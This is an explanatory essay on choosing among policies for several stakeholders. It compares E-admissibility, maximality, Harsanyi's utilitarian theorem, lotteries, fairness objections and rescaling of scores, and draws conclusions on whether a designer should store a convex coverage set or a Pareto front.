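Levi lets a chooser break ties among E-admissible options by taking the one with the highest worst case, which can lead to a stranger result. Between options 3 and 5, she takes option 5. If option 2 becomes available, option 5 is no longer E-admissible and she switches to option 3, although she never wanted option 2. Bradley considers this worse than the first violation, while Levi regards it as a natural result of having no complete ranking.

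*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) characterizes each rule by a set of axioms, so axioms alone don't settle which rule to use. Bradley defends maximality only as a way to reject bad options, and he thinks it keeps too many. For example, maximality keeps a policy that scores (1, 0.01) even when another scores (100, 0). The convex hull also includes the first policy, because it is best when the first stakeholder's weight is below about 0.0001, so removing it would require restricting the weights.

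### Lotteries and taking turns

A more practical argument against option 5 is that the lottery over options 2 and 3 gives both stakeholders an average of 2.4. If they can use the lottery and care about averages, they have no reason to want the 2.35 from option 5.

Bradley reports a stronger claim by Seidenfeld and co-authors, that E-admissibility satisfies a principle called mixing. Under this principle, an option that would be unacceptable if all lotteries were available is also unacceptable when they are not. Bradley finds this odd, because a lottery that nobody can choose seems irrelevant. Levi doesn't rely on lotteries either, and says that decisions where all of them are available are the exception.

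Randomizing is rarely a technical problem for software, since a program can always draw a random number, but people may still refuse the risk. Hayes and colleagues describe a reservoir whose operator must never adopt a policy that might flood the town below, however good its average outcome.

When a decision recurs, the stakeholders can take turns instead. Choosing option 2 in one week and option 3 in the next four gives each of them a total of 12, compared with 11.75 from five weeks of option 5. This requires them to plan the weeks together. Levi discusses a similar case that worried Peter Walley, the main advocate of maximality. A cautious committee offered gamble 1, and later gamble 2, might decline both, even though in version 1 the two gambles together would have given each stakeholder 10. Levi answers that a committee that expects both decisions should evaluate them as a single decision.

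Some decisions happen only once, such as where to build a railway. For these, the stakeholders need either a lottery or a compromise option.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued that a planner should use a weighted sum even if nobody ever draws a lottery. Lotteries enter his argument only as hypothetical comparisons that reveal how the planner values certain outcomes. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, relies on three premises, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out in modern form:

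1. Each stakeholder's ranking of lotteries fits expected utility theory.
2. The planner's ranking fits the theory too.
3. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, the planner ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for someone, she ranks it higher. (This is the ex-ante Pareto principle. "Ex ante" means before the draw.)

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. The first two are that any two lotteries can be compared and that the ranking is transitive. Continuity requires that if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it, which rules out infinitely large differences in value. Independence requires that if one lottery is better than another, it remains better after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

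With two stakeholders the proof is short. Scale each person's utility so that her worst outcome is 0 and her best is 1. Let $W(a,b)$ be the planner's utility for an outcome worth $a$ to the first and $b$ to the second, with $W(0,0) = 0$. Now compare two lotteries:

- an even chance of $(a,b)$ or $(0,0)$;
- an even chance of $(a,0)$ or $(0,b)$.

Each stakeholder has the same expected utility in both, $a/2$ for the first and $b/2$ for the second. By the third premise the planner must rank the lotteries equally, so

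$$\tfrac12 W(a,b) = \tfrac12 W(a,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,b).$$

For both stakeholders, $(a,0)$ is also exactly as good as a lottery that gives $(1,0)$ with probability $a$ and $(0,0)$ otherwise. Therefore $W(a,0) = a\,W(1,0)$, and likewise $W(0,b) = b\,W(0,1)$. Together these give

$$W(a,b) = a\,W(1,0) + b\,W(0,1),$$

which is a weighted sum. Both weights are positive, because $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are each better than $(0,0)$ for one person and no worse for the other.

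A planner who accepts the premises always chooses a point on the convex hull, so a convex coverage set is enough for her even if nobody knows her weights. Mongin (1994) quotes Harsanyi's description of the philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial". According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, even a planner who slightly violates the Pareto principle uses something close to a weighted sum.

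The theorem does not supply the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights, because the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary. Harsanyi accepted that the weights might depend on value judgments when people's utilities could not be compared objectively. His argument therefore supports keeping the hull but does not identify the best policy on it.

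The exact form of the Pareto principle also matters. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves that a weighted sum follows from a weaker version, which requires only that the planner be indifferent whenever everyone else is. Some weights can then be negative. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) chooses this version so that a planner can oppose a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. If any weight is negative, a convex coverage set computed for positive weights may not contain the planner's best policy.

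Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, so it does not cover stakeholders who disagree about the facts. Suppose two neighbours want to bet on the weather because each is sure of winning. A planner should not approve the bet just because both want it, since one of them must be wrong. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that a planner can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the uncertainty is resolved if people agree on the probabilities, but not in general if they disagree.

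### Fairness before and after the draw

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper, gives the best-known objection. Suppose two patients need a drug equally and there is only one dose. Giving it to either is equally good, so by independence, tossing a coin to decide is no better than giving it to the first patient outright. But many people think the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both patients a chance.

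Diamond's example supports using lotteries. A planner who agrees with him judges the stakeholders' average scores by a rule that favours balance, such as maximizing the lower average. As long as she may use mixture policies, she can build her preferred one from a convex coverage set. This smaller set is therefore still sufficient, even though Diamond's objection undermines Harsanyi's reason for the weighted sum.

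In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) replied in effect that no planner may give up the axioms, which he called "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions. An example of Bradley's shows that a planner who gives up independence can make a plan she will later want to break. Suppose a draw gives the stakeholders (0, 6) half of the time, and otherwise lets the planner choose between (10, 0) and (2, 8). Before the draw, the two plans average (5, 3) and (1, 7), so a planner who maximizes the lower of the two stakeholders' averages plans to choose (10, 0). But if she does get to choose, she will want to switch to (2, 8) because it has the higher minimum.

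Diamond's supporters can answer that she should keep to the drawn policy, because the second stakeholder had a fair chance of getting 6 and lost. The two sides disagree about whether a chance still counts after the draw. Designers can at least build a program that follows the drawn policy to the end, while a committee might demand another draw.

Other critics object to the result of the lottery. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept unanimity about certain outcomes but reject it for risky prospects. For them, the fact that both stakeholders expect more from the lottery does not justify ending at (0, 4), where one of them gets nothing. The choice between the best single option on the hull, the compromise and the lottery then depends on when they look at the scores:

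| Choice | Lower of the two average scores | Average of the lower score in each outcome | Worst score anyone can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Option 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Lottery over options 2 and 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 |

The lottery is best only in the first column. People who judge by the other two columns have good reason to want option 5, but a convex coverage set would leave them with option 3. The same choice arose with the three-reply language model, which could balance the groups on average by using replies that each pleased only one of them.

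### When scores are not welfare

Harsanyi's weighted sum adds utilities that describe how each person ranks lotteries, which a reward signal may not do. Suppose the six options have deterministic outcomes, and each stakeholder's utility is the logarithm of one plus her score, so each extra point matters less than the last. Option 5 then gives each of them a utility of 1.21. It has the highest weighted sum of utilities when the first stakeholder's weight is between about 0.25 and 0.38, so it is on the convex hull of the utilities but not on that of the scores.

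Both stakeholders now also prefer option 5 to the lottery, whose expected utilities are 1.11 and 1.20. A designer who applies Harsanyi's theorem to the raw scores would therefore discard option 5, even though a correct application of the theorem could select it. Using the Pareto front of outcomes that are certain avoids this mistake, because that front depends only on which outcomes each person prefers. It stays the same if each person's utility is any strictly increasing function of her score.

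A deeper dispute is whether even the correct utilities measure welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that the economist Amartya Sen dismissed Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics, and they argue against him. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the philosopher John Broome calls the possible gap between utility and well-being the "standard objection" to Harsanyi's argument. If the premises hold, the planner's ranking is a weighted sum of utilities whichever side is right, so the dispute affects what the sum means more than which set to store.

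### A second choice for everyone

An option that nobody ranks first can still be the easiest to agree on. Suppose one committee member gives the first stakeholder a weight of 0.3 and ranks option 2 first, then 5, then 3. Another gives a weight of 0.5 and ranks option 3 first, then 5. If they choose option 2, the second member loses 0.5 compared with her favourite. If they choose option 3, the first member loses 0.5. If they choose option 5, the first member loses 0.45 and the second loses 0.15.

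Bradley describes a rule that would choose option 5, because its largest loss across the admissible weightings is the smallest of any option. He thinks the rule deserves more study, although it violates both of the consistency principles above. If the committee accepts lotteries, a 50-50 lottery between options 2 and 3 does better, with an expected loss of 0.25 for each member. As before, the argument for storing option 5 holds only if the lottery is unacceptable.

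### Changing one stakeholder's scale

Utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves her ranking of all lotteries unchanged. A designer therefore needs to know which results survive such a change. Suppose stakeholder $i$'s scores become

$$V_i' = a_i V_i + b_i, \qquad a_i > 0.$$

The Pareto front does not change, because every comparison between two of her scores comes out as before. The convex hull does not change either if all positive weights are admissible. When weights $w_i$ make an option best on the old scores, the weights

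$$w_i' = \frac{w_i/a_i}{\sum_j w_j/a_j}$$

make it best on the new ones. Each $a_i$ cancels, and the constants $b_i$ add the same amount to every option's sum. The formula pairs every old weighting with exactly one new weighting, so any convex coverage set remains one.

This fails if the designer restricts the weights and then changes the scale of one stakeholder's scores. With the first stakeholder's weight between 0.28 and 0.70, options 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible, and maximality adds option 5. If we multiply her scores by 10 and keep the same bounds, option 6 beats every other option throughout the range, so it is the only one left under either rule. If we divide her scores by 10, only option 2 is left. To keep the original result after multiplying by 10, the designer would have to change the bounds to about 0.037 and 0.189.

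A statement such as "neither stakeholder should have more than 70 per cent of the weight" means nothing until someone fixes the units of each stakeholder's score. A common way to do this is to score each person from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. This treats the difference between worst and best as equally important for everyone, so a person who barely cares about the decision counts as much as one whose home is at stake.

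Maximin is even more sensitive to the scale used for each stakeholder's scores. On the original scores, it picks option 5. Multiplying the first stakeholder's scores by 10 changes option 4's scores to (5, 3) and makes maximin pick that option. Adding 2 to her original scores also makes maximin pick option 4, although adding a constant would not change the choice under a weighted sum.

If people's welfare cannot be compared on one scale, a designer can still compute the unrestricted convex coverage set and Pareto set, but has no basis for equal weights, bounds on the weights or a rule that protects the worse-off. Harsanyi was more optimistic about such comparisons, and thought it arbitrary to assume that two people differ in their capacity for satisfaction without an observable difference between them. This principle is a starting point for comparing similar people, but it helps less in comparing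 a farm's losses with a family's fear of floods.

### From these arguments to a design

Hayes and colleagues recommend what they call a utility-based approach, which starts from what the user will value. The designer first collects what is known about the user's utility and decides which kinds of policies are allowed, and together these determine the solution set. She then chooses an algorithm and, if the set has several policies, a way for the user to select one. Their reservoir example is a useful test of this approach, because farmers want the lake full for the irrigation season while people on the shore fear floods.

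The entries of the value vector can represent groups, such as farmers and residents, or goals, such as crop yield and flood safety. A designer can compute a Pareto set or a convex coverage set in either case, but dominance by itself protects only interests that have an entry. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a city that treats pollution as one objective and then notices high levels around a school. Neither set reliably protects the school until the designer gives it its own entry and computes the set again.

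The entries should also measure what people receive. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, found that one demographic group in a training programme was nearly 20 per cent less likely to secure an internship, a gap that can exist even when admission rates are equal. A stakeholder who has not decided how to score outcomes can have one entry for each way of scoring she considers possible. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies how to combine the preferences of such people.

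**Which weights are admissible?** If the final choice will maximize a weighted sum, a convex coverage set for the admissible weights suffices, and narrower bounds make it smaller. The designer should record the objectives' units with the bounds, because the meaning of a weight depends on them. If nobody can defend a common scale, she should admit all positive weights. If the stakeholders may use another rule, bounds on the weights can remove the best policy under that rule. For example, the range from 0.28 to 0.70 eliminates option 4, which is the best choice for stakeholders who first guarantee the second stakeholder a score of 3.

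When stakeholders use different discount factors, the best policy for one weighted sum may have to change over time even if the weights are fixed, so a convex coverage set of stationary policies is no longer enough. For example, if farmers discount at 0.9 per step and residents at 0.5, the farmers' rewards count about 19 times as much relative to the residents' after five steps as they did at the start.

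If the stakeholders accept mixture policies and judge average scores, a convex coverage set suffices for any increasing utility function. If they insist on a deterministic policy and may not use a weighted sum, they need a Pareto coverage set, including policies that vary over time. A convex coverage set may not suffice if they only allow randomization within a single policy. Bian and colleagues note that weighted sums can miss Pareto optimal policies when the class of allowed policies is not convex, as with many neural networks, so they use a form of Chebyshev scalarization. A designer who may keep several networks and draw one at random can make up for the missed policies without Chebyshev scalarization.

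The choice of set depends on whether stakeholders judge a policy by its average returns or by each individual outcome. This makes no difference if utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. For other utility functions, a convex coverage set of average returns is safe only if stakeholders judge the averages. If they judge each outcome and nothing in the process is random, a Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies suffices, because each policy has just one outcome. If the process includes random events, such as floods and droughts, even the Pareto front of average returns can omit the policy they want, so the designer has to compare distributions of returns.

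The right set depends on who will choose the policy and how. An official who will apply a published price or weighting needs only a convex coverage set. A council that will negotiate, vote or set minimum levels for each group needs a Pareto coverage set, unless it has agreed to accept mixtures of policies and judge them by their average scores. Hayes and colleagues object to leaving the choice of policy to engineers, who make it without noticing when they adjust a reward function until the behaviour looks acceptable.

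If the council wants a fair policy and accepts a common scale, it can shorten the Pareto front with Lorenz dominance, which Hayes and colleagues describe for altruistic agents. For two people, the rule replaces each pair of scores with the lower score and the total, then applies Pareto dominance to the new pairs. Option 3 becomes (2, 5), which has the highest total, and option 5 becomes (2.35, 4.7), which has the highest minimum. The council would see only these two, because they dominate the other four. A convex coverage set would keep options 1, 2, 3 and 6.

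### What each mistake costs

Leaving out a compromise does no harm if the stakeholders use a weighted sum, or if they accept lotteries and judge by averages. If two stakeholders reject lotteries and use maximin, leaving out option 5 reduces the lower of their scores from 2.35 to 2. A minimum requirement can make the loss much larger. If the second stakeholder must receive at least 2.2, option 2 is the only acceptable option in the convex coverage set, and the first stakeholder gets 0 instead of 2.35.

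This mistake is also hard to notice. Stakeholders who see a list of good policies may conclude that no compromise exists. They might then settle for an extreme policy or abandon the talks, and nobody would connect the failure to a step in the algorithm.

A Pareto front can contain more policies than a committee will read. The doubling example with ten choices has 1,024. Someone then has to prepare a shortlist, and that person gains influence over the result. Computing the full front may also be impossible, so a designer who insists on it may deliver nothing. Hayes and colleagues suggest asking for more information about preferences when the set becomes too large.

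Once the set has been computed, stakeholders can avoid reading through much of it. Hayes and colleagues mention a method that asks users to compare pairs of policies and learns a model of their utility from the answers. In the doubling example, someone whose satisfaction rises up to a favourite split and falls beyond it could find that split in ten questions, each comparing two neighbouring policies and ruling out half of those that remain. These questions can only find policies that the designer has computed. If the rule for choosing a policy is still undecided and the Pareto front is practical to compute, it is therefore better to store the front, even coarsely, and shorten the list when the stakeholders meet.
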